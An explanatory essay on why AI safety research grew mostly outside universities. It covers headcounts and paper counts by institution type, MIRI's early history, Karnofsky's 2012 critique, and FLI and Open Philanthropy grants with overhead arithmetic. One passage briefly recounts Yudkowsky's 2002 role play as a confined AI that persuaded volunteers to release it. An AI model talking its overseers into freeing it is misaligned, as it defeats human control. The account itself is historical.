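# Why AI safety research developed mostly outside universities

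## What counts as AI safety research, and how much of it universities do

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its best-known branch, alignment, aims to make such systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers in other branches study the internal workings of AI models (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities, or consider what rules companies and governments should adopt. The oldest organisation in the field, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American charity, was founded in 2000. Since then, charities, AI companies and people living on personal grants have done much of the research, whereas most sciences developed in university departments. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) describes the community in the usual way, as one that "has developed mainly outside of the academy".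 How far that is true depends on what one counts as safety research, and on whether one counts people or papers.

### How universities organise research, and the alternatives

A university divides its research among departments, roughly one for each recognised discipline. The department hires professors, admits doctoral students and decides what both ought to know, so a subject with its own department has a steady supply of posts and trained people. A new professor usually starts on probation. After some years, colleagues and outside specialists review the professor's record, and the university either grants tenure, a permanent post, or lets the appointment end. The professor runs a small group made up largely of doctoral students, who learn research over several years by doing it under supervision. Much of the money comes from grants that the professor wins from public agencies or foundations,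 and the university keeps a share, called overhead, for buildings and administration.

A research group submits its results to a journal or conference, where outside specialists assess each paper in a process called peer review before the editors accept it. In AI, conferences matter more than journals, especially three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Many authors also post a preprint, a version of the paper made public before peer review or without it. Accepted papers help a professor win grants and tenure, and grants pay for the students who write the next papers.

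A safety nonprofit is a charity or similar body, outside any university or AI company, whose main work is AI safety. It employs researchers as ordinary staff, gets most of its money from donations, awards no degrees and can publish in any form. A company safety team researches the safety of AI systems within an AI developer, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Its members can work directly on their employer's frontier models (the most capable models of the day), and the employer makes the final decision on what they publish. An independent researcher works for no institution and lives on a personal grant or savings. Since 2023 there have also been government bodies, the largest being the UK's AI Security Institute.

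People who study the field often group companies, nonprofits, government bodies and university centres together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) uses a list of safety labs that includes Anthropic, Google Research, MIRI, the AI Security Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which belongs to the University of California, Berkeley. This grouping is reasonable for collecting papers, but a safety organisation is not necessarily outside a university. Assuming that it is causes a good deal of confusion about the claim that safety research developed mostly outside universities.

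### Narrow and broad definitions

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest definition, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and misinformation. They think many safety researchers would agree with it if shown it, but that the same researchers often treat those topics as marginal or as part of another field, and reserve the label for catastrophic risks from future systems. Both usages are current, and they give very different totals for the amount of safety research.

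The narrow usage often depends on why the research was done. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) lists research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a large scale. It includes only works "motivated by, and substantively informing" that problem. In the discussion under the database, one of the compilers called papers by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks "very borderline" and on reflection would have left them out, because such papers would probably exist even if nobody worried about transformative AI. This rule is sensible for a database meant to help donors, but it excludes work that the ordinary incentives of a computer science department would have produced anyway. A count based on motive will therefore tend to show universities doing little AI safety research.

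A count by topic suggests that AI safety is a mainly academic field. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed literature for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers found by following citations from 11 influential works, and cut 2,783 candidates to 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which are far from the worries that led people to found MIRI. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their method misses most preprints, much company research, and the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where part of the field conducts its discussions. Because the review was built on journal and conference indexes, it was almost certain to find a mainly academic field.

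### Counting people

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has the fullest public list of how many people work in the field. In September 2025 he listed 70 organisations doing technical safety research, 67 of them still active, and estimated the staff of each. The active ones had 604 full-time equivalent staff in total. His earlier estimate for 2022 was about 300. The careers charity 80,000 Hours published a similar figure in January 2023. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* gives about 400 people (90% confidence interval 200 to 1,000) working directly on existential risk from AI, three quarters of them on technical research.

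McAleese did not sort his list by type of institution, but the names make it possible. Sixteen of the active entries are university groups. The largest is the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20 posts, followed by David Krueger's group (15) and David Bau's (12). CHAI, the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, Sharon Li's group at Wisconsin and Yaodong Yang's at Peking University have 10 each. Then come the groups of Jacob Steinhardt (9) and Vincent Conitzer (8), those of Dawn Song and Max Tegmark and a Harvard student team (5 each), Scott Niekum and He He (4 each), Shi Feng (3) and Roman Yampolskiy (1). The sum is

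20 + 15 + 12 + (4 × 10) + 9 + 8 + (3 × 5) + (2 × 4) + 3 + 1 = 131,

or 22% of the 604. The remaining posts divide as follows.

| Where the 604 active technical posts were, September 2025 | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| UK government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups, training programmes and individuals | 332 | 55% |

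The last row includes some organisations that mainly support research by others, such as MATS, which offers mentored fellowships but no degree, and the shared research centres Constellation and LISA. Excluding these three, which have 48 posts in total, raises the university share only to 24%. The rows in McAleese's separate list of policy, governance and advocacy organisations add up to 489 posts. The plainly academic bodies (two centres at Cambridge and one each at Georgetown and Stanford) have 53 of them, about a ninth. Even that share is probably too high, because a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 posts, commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work related to advanced AI.

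The most serious objection came from Ben, a CHAI researcher, who wrote in the comments that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Ben said that many academics work on safety, some of them more or less full time, without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. He also said that CHAI had 18 technical posts instead of 10 and that many Chinese groups were missing. McAleese agreed with the general point. He had found organisations with an AI search tool and then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. That method would find a nonprofit with "safety" in its name but miss a professor who spends half her time on the subject. Earlier, in reply to a question from the forum user Vaipan, McAleese had said he suspected that academic safety work was growing faster than the new organisations.

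For universities to hold half of the posts, McAleese would have to have missed about 340 full-time academics, even if he missed nobody elsewhere. He did miss people elsewhere. In comments on the LessWrong copy of his post, one reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40, where McAleese had 30, and another was surprised at how low his figure for Anthropic was. But a third reader noticed that each revision of the data had raised the estimates for past years, and guessed that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. If that is right and most of the missing people are academics, the university share could approach half. The 22% is best read as the university share among people whose employer or group is publicly identified with AI safety, and it looks reliable enough for that population.

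The list cannot be used to work out shares for earlier years, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had its present number of staff from the day it opened. This gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. The model also puts the whole field at roughly 50 people in 2015, while a reader who was around then remembered at most 30.

### Counting papers

Counting papers gives a different result, at least for recent years. A classification posted in July 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 on. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to identify work on the safety of frontier systems, and put fairness, hallucination and general reliability in other classes. This definition is fairly narrow, though it is based on topic.

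| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (before NeurIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on safety | 9 | 26 | 31 | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 999 |
| As a share of all accepted papers | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |

Silva found a similar rise across ten conferences, from 34 safety papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The two counts are not fully independent, because both used language models from the DeepSeek family. However, Silva also ran a sample through another developer's model, and 98% of the decisions to keep or drop a paper matched.

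The July 2026 team then searched the full texts for author affiliations or acknowledgements that tied the papers to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such ties in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The number of papers with these ties grew thirtyfold, but their share fell from over half to about a sixth. Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, and the search missed ties outside the first page and the first part of the acknowledgements. Still, it is hard to dispute that most of the growth came from authors without ties to the listed groups.

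These figures separate the dedicated community from everyone else, so the other 804 papers are not a count of university research. The tracked organisations include academic bodies such as Mila, the Montreal institute closely tied to that city's universities, which ranks second among the organisations that led papers. The 150 also include papers by any professor whose grant came from a tracked donor. Some of the 804 must come from companies missing from the list.

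*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The universities had 795 papers on "safety and reliability", which the study defines broadly enough to include bias and privacy, and the companies had 383. Crediting each institution only for its share of a paper's authors reduces the totals to 438 and 255, with universities still accounting for 63%.

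The order reverses when citations are counted, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each collecting far more for safety work than any of the six universities, even though the dataset lacks one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Citations measure attention, and a company with a widely used product gets attention that a university group does not, so they are weak evidence of who did the better research. They do help explain why people think of AI safety research as something companies do. Strauss and colleagues left out nonprofits, and six universities are a small part of academia, so their ratio does not describe the whole field. The ratio still makes it likely that university authors wrote a large part of the 804 papers without a known tie.

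The broadest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, or about 2% of all AI research. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the biggest producers, and Google led only among highly cited articles. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford at the top. ETO's staff trained a classifier to catch everything "in the ballpark" of safety, including algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning. The July 2026 classification found 114 safety papers at the three main conferences from 2019 to 2022. ETO searched a far larger literature, which explains part of the gap between 114 and 30,000, but much of the rest is due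 to its broader definition of safety.

### The case that academia's share was large all along

These counts don't show whether the academic papers helped with the problem that the dedicated community cares about. In 2020 a doctoral student argued that they did, in an Effective Altruism Forum essay called *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and was an early funder of AI safety.) The essay starts from the small size of the dedicated community. About 110 AI researchers appeared in one thorough review of the safety work of 2019, while between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Even if only a small fraction of academic work was relevant, it might be as large as the whole dedicated effort.

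To size the sliver, the author split academic AI work into a share C that makes systems more capable and a share S that makes present systems safer. Some capabilities work also improves short-term safety; call that fraction CS. Some short-term safety work carries over to the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI; call that fraction SL. The relevant share of academic work is then

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

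The author multiplied this by the number of academics and reduced the result by 80%, assuming that adjacent work is worth a fifth as much as work aimed directly at the problem. The inputs were guesses, and the author warns readers not to trust the average outputs. With 84,000 academics and the 80% reduction, academia counts as 16,800 dedicated researchers times SR, so SR must be about 0.65% for the total to reach 110. ETO's later figure of 2% for S would be enough if a third of that work carried over. That does not seem far-fetched, and it is easy to see why the argument persuaded people.

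The disagreement is over the size of the discount. A commenter whom others in the thread call Buck gave about 30% weight to the essay being roughly right. He thought alignment needed focused attention, and that people trying to solve something else would rarely solve its core problems by accident. He guessed that the dedicated community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which implies a discount much steeper than 80%. He also noted that the author had named nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then two from the dedicated community in 2019 alone that seemed more significant than any of the nine. The author replied that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind. Another commenter, Vojta, could imagine that working on a relevant topic without the larger problem in view reduced the work's usefulness by 10% or by 98%. Nobody had a way to measure the discount,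 and the later paper counts do not measure it either.

This exchange is only partly a dispute about universities, though people sometimes cite it as one. The author estimated that "maybe a third" of the dedicated community's work took place at universities, and counted that third on the dedicated side to avoid counting it twice. If Buck's 70% is right and the third applies to it, work at universities accounts for about 23 of the 70 percentage points. If the other 30 points were academic too, as in the essay's model, the total is 53%. This figure is unreliable because it multiplies one guess by another, but it shows that someone could hold the sceptical view of mainstream academia and still find that about half of the valuable work happened at universities.

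The claim that AI safety research developed mostly outside universities therefore holds for dedicated research, meaning work by people whose main job is preventing serious harm from advanced AI. About two thirds of that work was outside universities in 2020, according to a guess in the essay, as were nearly four fifths of the known technical posts in 2025, according to McAleese's list. The two figures were produced by different methods, so they may not reflect a real shift away from universities. If safety research is defined broadly, the claim is false for the whole period covered by ETO's data, which begin in 2017, because universities were among the largest producers throughout. For conference papers on frontier safety, the claim has been doubtful at best since 2024, when the number of papers rose sharply and most of the new authors had no visible tie to the community of dedicated researchers.

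There is no useful count for the years before 2017. McAleese's list has only five organisations founded before 2016, two of them at universities (the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Yampolskiy's one-person effort at Louisville). A percentage means little with so few organisations, and their histories are better evidence. Many university researchers did study how AI systems fail, so what needs explaining is why people who wanted to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI mostly joined or founded organisations outside universities.

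## 2000 to 2014: the first organisations form without a department

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" is runaway growth of machine intelligence far beyond the human level. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The institute took its present name, MIRI, in 2013. Yudkowsky held no academic post and, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, never attended college.

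MIRI was founded to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, according to its history page. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that such a machine would not adopt human values by itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It still meant to build the machine, and until 2006 it wrote on its tax returns that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having goals compatible with what people want.

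In 2001 the institute began taking donations, published a long design document called "Creating Friendly AI", and started work on Flare, an AI programming language that it abandoned in 2003. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, an idea he named coherent extrapolated volition. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and that winter the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote the essays on reasoning that led to the forum LessWrong, while the institute ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit.

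The institute was still small in February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed its staff. Karnofsky (2011) put its costs at about $500,000 a year. Four full-time salaries, ranging from $36,000 to $80,000, came to $226,000, and a residential programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. Together these took about four fifths of the budget. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the institute had received over the previous year.

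### Why computer science was not a natural home

Computer scientists usually earn university posts by producing results that colleagues can check by running a program or following a proof, but the institute studied a machine that nobody knew how to build. Karnofsky (2012) compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone had the internet, or perhaps even a computer. The nearest thing to an experiment was a role play that involved no AI. Twice in 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade a volunteer to release it, and both volunteers did.

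There was also no list of problems that a professor could give to a doctoral student. As late as October 2013, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

Researchers did have some places to publish. A small field called machine ethics already dealt with how to make machines behave ethically, and in 2011 a LessWrong commenter listed journals that took such work, including *Minds and Machines*, *Ethics and Information Technology* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. But the literature was tiny (about two dozen works by 2004, on one estimate), and much of it was philosophy. Such articles would probably have done little for the career of a young computer scientist, whose colleagues looked first at the large AI conferences.

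The institute also had few senior allies. Karnofsky told its staff in 2011 that the more famous people who ought to know better than he did mostly seemed to ignore their arguments. The AI professor David Krueger, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". The institute did have some admirers. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, by then a donor, quoted the Google researcher Moshe Looks, who had told an Oxford conference that AI developers really should listen to Yudkowsky. Looks led Google's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in every area, but he could not offer anyone a university post.

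The institute does not seem to have asked a computer science department to host it, and at least one staff member saw advantages in working outside one. Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows' programme, told Karnofsky that a proposed new group would let scientists concentrate on their work "without worrying about teaching or grant applications".

### Whether to publish in journals

The Singularity Institute was outside the university system, but it still had to decide whether to write for academics. Staff told Karnofsky in 2011 that they were trying to get into traditional journals, partly to raise the institute's prestige. Luke Muehlhauser, who had quit an IT job after the institute accepted him as a visiting fellow, made the fullest case for this in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, which he posted by April 2011. He pointed out that, unlike almost every other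 research institute of its age, the institute had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals. He thought journal articles would impress donors, make the institute look less like a cult, and attract some useful criticism. He also thought they might bring in able people from machine ethics who had never heard of Yudkowsky.

Muehlhauser used Yudkowsky's 2004 paper to show how much work it would take to prepare such writing for a journal. Yudkowsky had introduced the word "volition" for what a person would choose if not mistaken about the facts. Philosophers already had a large literature on "informed desires", and a journal would expect him to use a term from that literature and cite the people who had used it. He had also used "extrapolation" both for correcting a person's mistake about how to get what they want and for changing what they want, which philosophers distinguish for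 good reasons. Anyone fixing these problems would first have to read hundreds of articles.

Soon afterwards Muehlhauser argued the opposite in a post, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that essays on websites seemed to have had more influence than their journal versions, that articles took a lot of time and money, and that journals disliked novelty. He added that it was easier to influence established academics and let them do the publishing, as his colleague Carl Shulman was doing. One commenter mentioned that a philosophy dissertation at Rutgers had named "Creating Friendly AI" as one of its three inspirations, alongside works by John Stuart Mill and John Rawls, but still wanted the institute to publish in mainstream venues. Another argued that peer review usually improves a paper and stops authors from misdescribing earlier work, which non-specialists cannot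 easily check. This was a good reason to use journals, because few people outside the institute's circle knew its subject well enough to judge its work without peer review.

Staff gave Karnofsky a separate reason for keeping some work private. They wanted Friendly AI built before the unfriendly kind, and releasing general insights into how to build AGI could help the wrong project. Karnofsky answered that people with such insights should be able to demonstrate them in harmless areas, such as speech recognition or translation. The worry lasted, and in 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default.

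By mid-2012 Muehlhauser had dropped both of his earlier positions for a compromise. The institute would keep doing its research in conversation, on mailing lists and on LessWrong, and would write papers to gain credibility and reach busy people who ignored anything that was not peer-reviewed.

Most of the resulting work appeared in edited books. Yudkowsky had already written two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. A Springer volume, *Singularity Hypotheses*, then included two chapters from the institute. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) drew on psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) discussed how likely human-level AI was to arrive this century and whether far more capable systems would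 soon follow. The institute could cite these chapters, but they contained no method that an AI researcher could test on a working system.

### Karnofsky's critique and the institute's reply

GiveWell (2010) had already judged that the risks from AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

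Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on the institute's AI, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked an apparently airtight argument that it was Friendly. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute had neglected a safer design, an AGI built as a "tool" that would report its conclusions without acting on them, much as Google Maps displays a good route and lets the user decide whether to take it. Researchers could use such a tool to test ideas about safety. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would become irrelevant or meaningless.

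Yudkowsky replied that calling an AI a tool did not make the underlying mathematics much easier to get right. Neither side could test its claim, so donors had to judge the people involved instead.

Karnofsky found little evidence of the institute's ability. It had few impressive endorsements for claims of such importance. Its supporters named Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but after hearing both men speak, Karnofsky suspected that they disagreed with its main ideas. The institute published little for its size, and its core staff seemed busier with LessWrong and rationality training than with AI. It had also passed up chances to test itself against outside standards. Karnofsky would have accepted commercial success or a prestigious award as evidence of ability, not only journal articles. He was also troubled by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He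 advised donors who cared about human extinction to set their money aside for a future organisation.

Many of MIRI's supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument, and so did MIRI's leaders. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had still thought it was his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters.

At a university, hiring committees and peer reviewers would have judged the work before a donor had to, providing some of the evidence that Karnofsky found lacking. Without them, he had to assess the theory himself, although he had told the staff a year earlier that he knew very little about AI research. His complaint about the lack of endorsements is fair, but that lack counts less against the ideas than against the organisation, because hardly any senior AI researchers had studied the subject closely enough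 to endorse or refute work on it.

The institute conceded many of the objections. Muehlhauser, who had become its executive director, read a draft and said that the objections were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in writing. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he took over, he phoned the institute's advisers and most told him nobody there had asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation. Muehlhauser also admitted that the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He said it had concentrated on building a following because until recently it had neither the money nor the people for a proper research team.

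Some reforms, such as having three or four people check the bank accounts regularly, were under way before the critique appeared. From 2013 the institute concentrated on mathematical problems and invited outside researchers to workshops, though outside specialists did not formally review the resulting papers until some years later.

### A voice in philosophy

Bostrom was meanwhile making similar arguments from Oxford, where he directed the Future of Humanity Institute. A 2003 philosophy paper popularised his example of an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. In 2014 Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence*, which argues that people might be unable to control a machine much more capable than themselves and should work on the problem before anyone builds one. Other philosophers took an interest too. Chalmers's article about machines that design ever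 more intelligent machines was the subject of a symposium with 26 contributions, to which he replied in *The Singularity*.

In the 2011 argument over journals, one LessWrong commenter suggested a division of labour in which Bostrom's institute wrote for journals and Yudkowsky's did not. This is roughly what happened, but it did not produce university posts in AI, because a good book by a philosopher gave computer science departments no particular reason to hire anyone. Roman Yampolskiy at Louisville was a rare computer scientist who worked on the subject from an existing university post. The computer scientist Stuart Russell did not found Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI until 2016.

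### Which causes were present by 2014

The price of computing cannot explain why this work began outside universities. The institute's work consisted of essays, mathematics and discussion, and its staff mentioned no computing costs when they went through their budget with Karnofsky. Even people who trained language models needed only a handful of graphics processors until well into the 2010s, according to Transformer, and a university group could afford those.

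High company pay also doesn't explain why the first organisations formed outside universities. In 2000 there were no company safety teams to outbid a university, and the institute's pay of $36,000 a year was not what drew people to it. Transformer describes people in the early 2010s going to DeepMind for more resources, research time and prestige than universities offered. That may have drawn away a few who would otherwise have tried a university department, but the institute was already about ten years old by then.

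Expecting AGI soon was probably not why the institute worked outside universities, at least by 2012, when Karnofsky summarised its view as some chance of AGI within the next 20 to 100 years. That left time to train several generations of doctoral students. Rejection by public funders cannot explain much either, since in late 2013 Muehlhauser still listed grant writing among the things the institute was trying out. Fear of being refused tenure may have discouraged some young academics, but it did not apply to a founder without a degree.

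Donors matter more, because the institute could not have survived, or worked without a department, without their money. But there is little sign that they preferred it to stay outside academia. Muehlhauser expected journal articles to please them, and Karnofsky, the most demanding prospective donor, wanted the institute to have more recognition from outsiders.

The lack of a discipline best explains why AI safety research developed mostly outside universities in these years. Yudkowsky lacked the credentials usually needed for a university post, but Bostrom had them and still ended up in philosophy. AI safety had no agreed problems, experiments or senior specialists around which a computer science department could build a post. The founders' plans also contributed, because people who intended to build an AI themselves had little reason to ask a university for permission.

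## 2015 to 2020: private donors decide who does the research

In 2012 Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to save their money for some future organisation. The first large sums arrived in 2015, and most went to universities.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity founded in 2014, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. The founders of DeepMind and AI research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk said he agreed with them and promised $10 million, according to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI then invited proposals, and nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million.

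Musk's donation paid for $6 million of grants in this round. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that GiveWell had created with the foundation Good Ventures, had just made AI risk one of its priorities and was following the applications closely. It added $1,186,000 once its staff saw that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. On 1 July the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 winners, and its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists each winner's institution and award.

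| FLI grants of 2015 | Grants | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's new centre at Oxford | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Other university recipients | 29 | $4,454,343 | 66% |
| Recipients outside universities | 7 | $750,487 | 11% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | |

The report gives a total of $7.1 million, more than its listed awards add up to, while the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The table counts IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, as a university. Two other entries are doubtful. Jacob Steinhardt's $88,050 is listed under Stanford but was for a summer programme run by a charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. Wendell Wallach's $180,000 is listed under Yale but seems to have been for workshops at the Hastings Center, an independent bioethics institute. Counting these two awards as outside universities would raise the outside share to about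 15%.

Most of the winners were established academics. Stuart Russell received $342,727, the largest project grant, for work on giving machines human values. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State, then president of the main American AI association, received $200,000 to study how a system can recognise a situation its designers had not foreseen. MIRI received $250,000 for its mathematical research and $49,310 for AI Impacts, a forecasting project. Russell, Steinhardt and Vincent Conitzer, another winner, later led university groups that appear in McAleese's 2025 list, so at least some of the academics FLI funded stayed with the subject.

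### What the small grants bought

The typical grant was too small to pay for a position. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. FLI had pushed budgets down by telling finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds of review. Open Philanthropy thought the low budgets might partly explain both this and why the winners did rather little work on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models.

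A professor with $60,000 a year can take up a new topic but can't build a group around it. Safety grants also tempt academics to describe existing work in new words. FLI called this "fishing for money" and said it would not fund it. Open Philanthropy still reported in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that it had become more concerned about academics who used safety grants to continue work they would have done anyway.

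The rest of that assessment was more encouraging. By then the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the round before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought nine others were promising and would probably not have happened without the money. He also judged that eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism who were fairly likely to have done similar work anyway. Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements. If they are right, the money made less difference to people already committed to the subject than to some of the newcomers.

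### The Berkeley centre

Open Philanthropy's next large university grant went to a single center. In August 2016 it gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5,555,550 over five years so that Russell could launch CHAI. This award was nearly as large as all of FLI's university grants combined.

Open Philanthropy had been studying how earlier philanthropists started new fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. It hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would attract researchers who were curious about safety and establish the subject as part of machine learning. It also wanted to back Russell, who had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks. That was a good reason to fund Berkeley, but it also meant that Open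 Philanthropy had no obvious candidate for a similar second centre.

Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant came to $1.1 million a year. He also had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, but most of this money was already committed. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a five-year grant of $11,955,246 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*). That is about $2.4 million a year, or about a third of the $7 million Russell had estimated the centre could eventually spend.

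Donors also showed an interest in universities by funding doctoral students. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a scholarship scheme for students in AI, awarded a total of $7,465,000 to its classes of 2019 to 2022.

### How private grants fit university rules

A private donor can decide quickly. Russell had also applied to the US government's National Science Foundation for a grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years. The final deadline for proposals was January 2017, and a decision would take at least a few more months, so Open Philanthropy chose not to wait. The Future of Life Institute's open competition was slower than a grant to one known professor, but still fairly quick. Its *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists the call for proposals on 22 January, the winners on 1 July and the first payments on 1 September.

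University researchers needed more approvals than other applicants. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *An International Request for Proposals* allowed anyone to lead a project, with or without academic credentials. But an academic who reached the second round needed the university's permission to lead, the head of department's signature, and a host in the department whose post would outlast the grant. A professor could easily meet this last condition, but a junior researcher on a short contract had to depend on a senior colleague. An independent researcher needed only an organisation willing to administer the money, and FLI offered to suggest one.

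Donors can fund university research through either a sponsored grant or a gift. University research offices usually treat a sponsored grant much like a contract, and agree the budget, reports and conditions with the donor before anyone can spend the money. A gift comes with fewer conditions and often little or no overhead, but the donor has less say in how it is used. Open Philanthropy has made gifts too, and used that term for the $264,666 it gave to an Oxford project on protecting advanced AI systems from theft.

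Overhead causes the most arithmetic. Universities normally state the rate as a percentage of the direct costs of research (salaries, travel, equipment) and add it on top. A grant of G dollars at a rate r therefore leaves

D = G ÷ (1 + r)

for the research itself. For a grant of $500,000, the results are as follows.

| Overhead rate | Left for research | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $454,545 | $45,455 |
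| 15% (FLI's maximum) | $434,783 | $65,217 |
| 55% | $322,581 | $177,419 |

At a 55% rate, the university takes about 35% of the grant, because it applies the rate only to the money left for research. Universities often exempt some costs, such as large equipment, so the real deduction would be somewhat lower. The university would take $131,964 more at 55% than at 10%, enough to run one of FLI's $60,000-a-year projects for more than two years.

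A donor who caps overhead at 15% gets more research for the money, but the cap doesn't reduce the university's actual overhead costs. If the 55% rate reflects those costs, the university spends $239,131 on overhead to support $434,783 of research. The donor pays $65,217 of this, and the university has to cover the remaining $174,000 or so. A university may accept this for a prestigious grant, but only if someone asks, and Open Philanthropy found that some of FLI's applicants did not know when, or whether, they were supposed to negotiate. Nonprofits also pay for rent and accountants, but they can budget for these as ordinary expenses, so comparing overhead rates alone exaggerates how much a donor saves by avoiding universities.

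FLI paid its three-year grants as a series of one-year grants because of how Musk's money reached it. Some recipients said this complicated hiring, since their universities had to approve plans for staff whose second year of pay was not yet certain. Open Philanthropy concluded that true multi-year grants would be easier for everyone.

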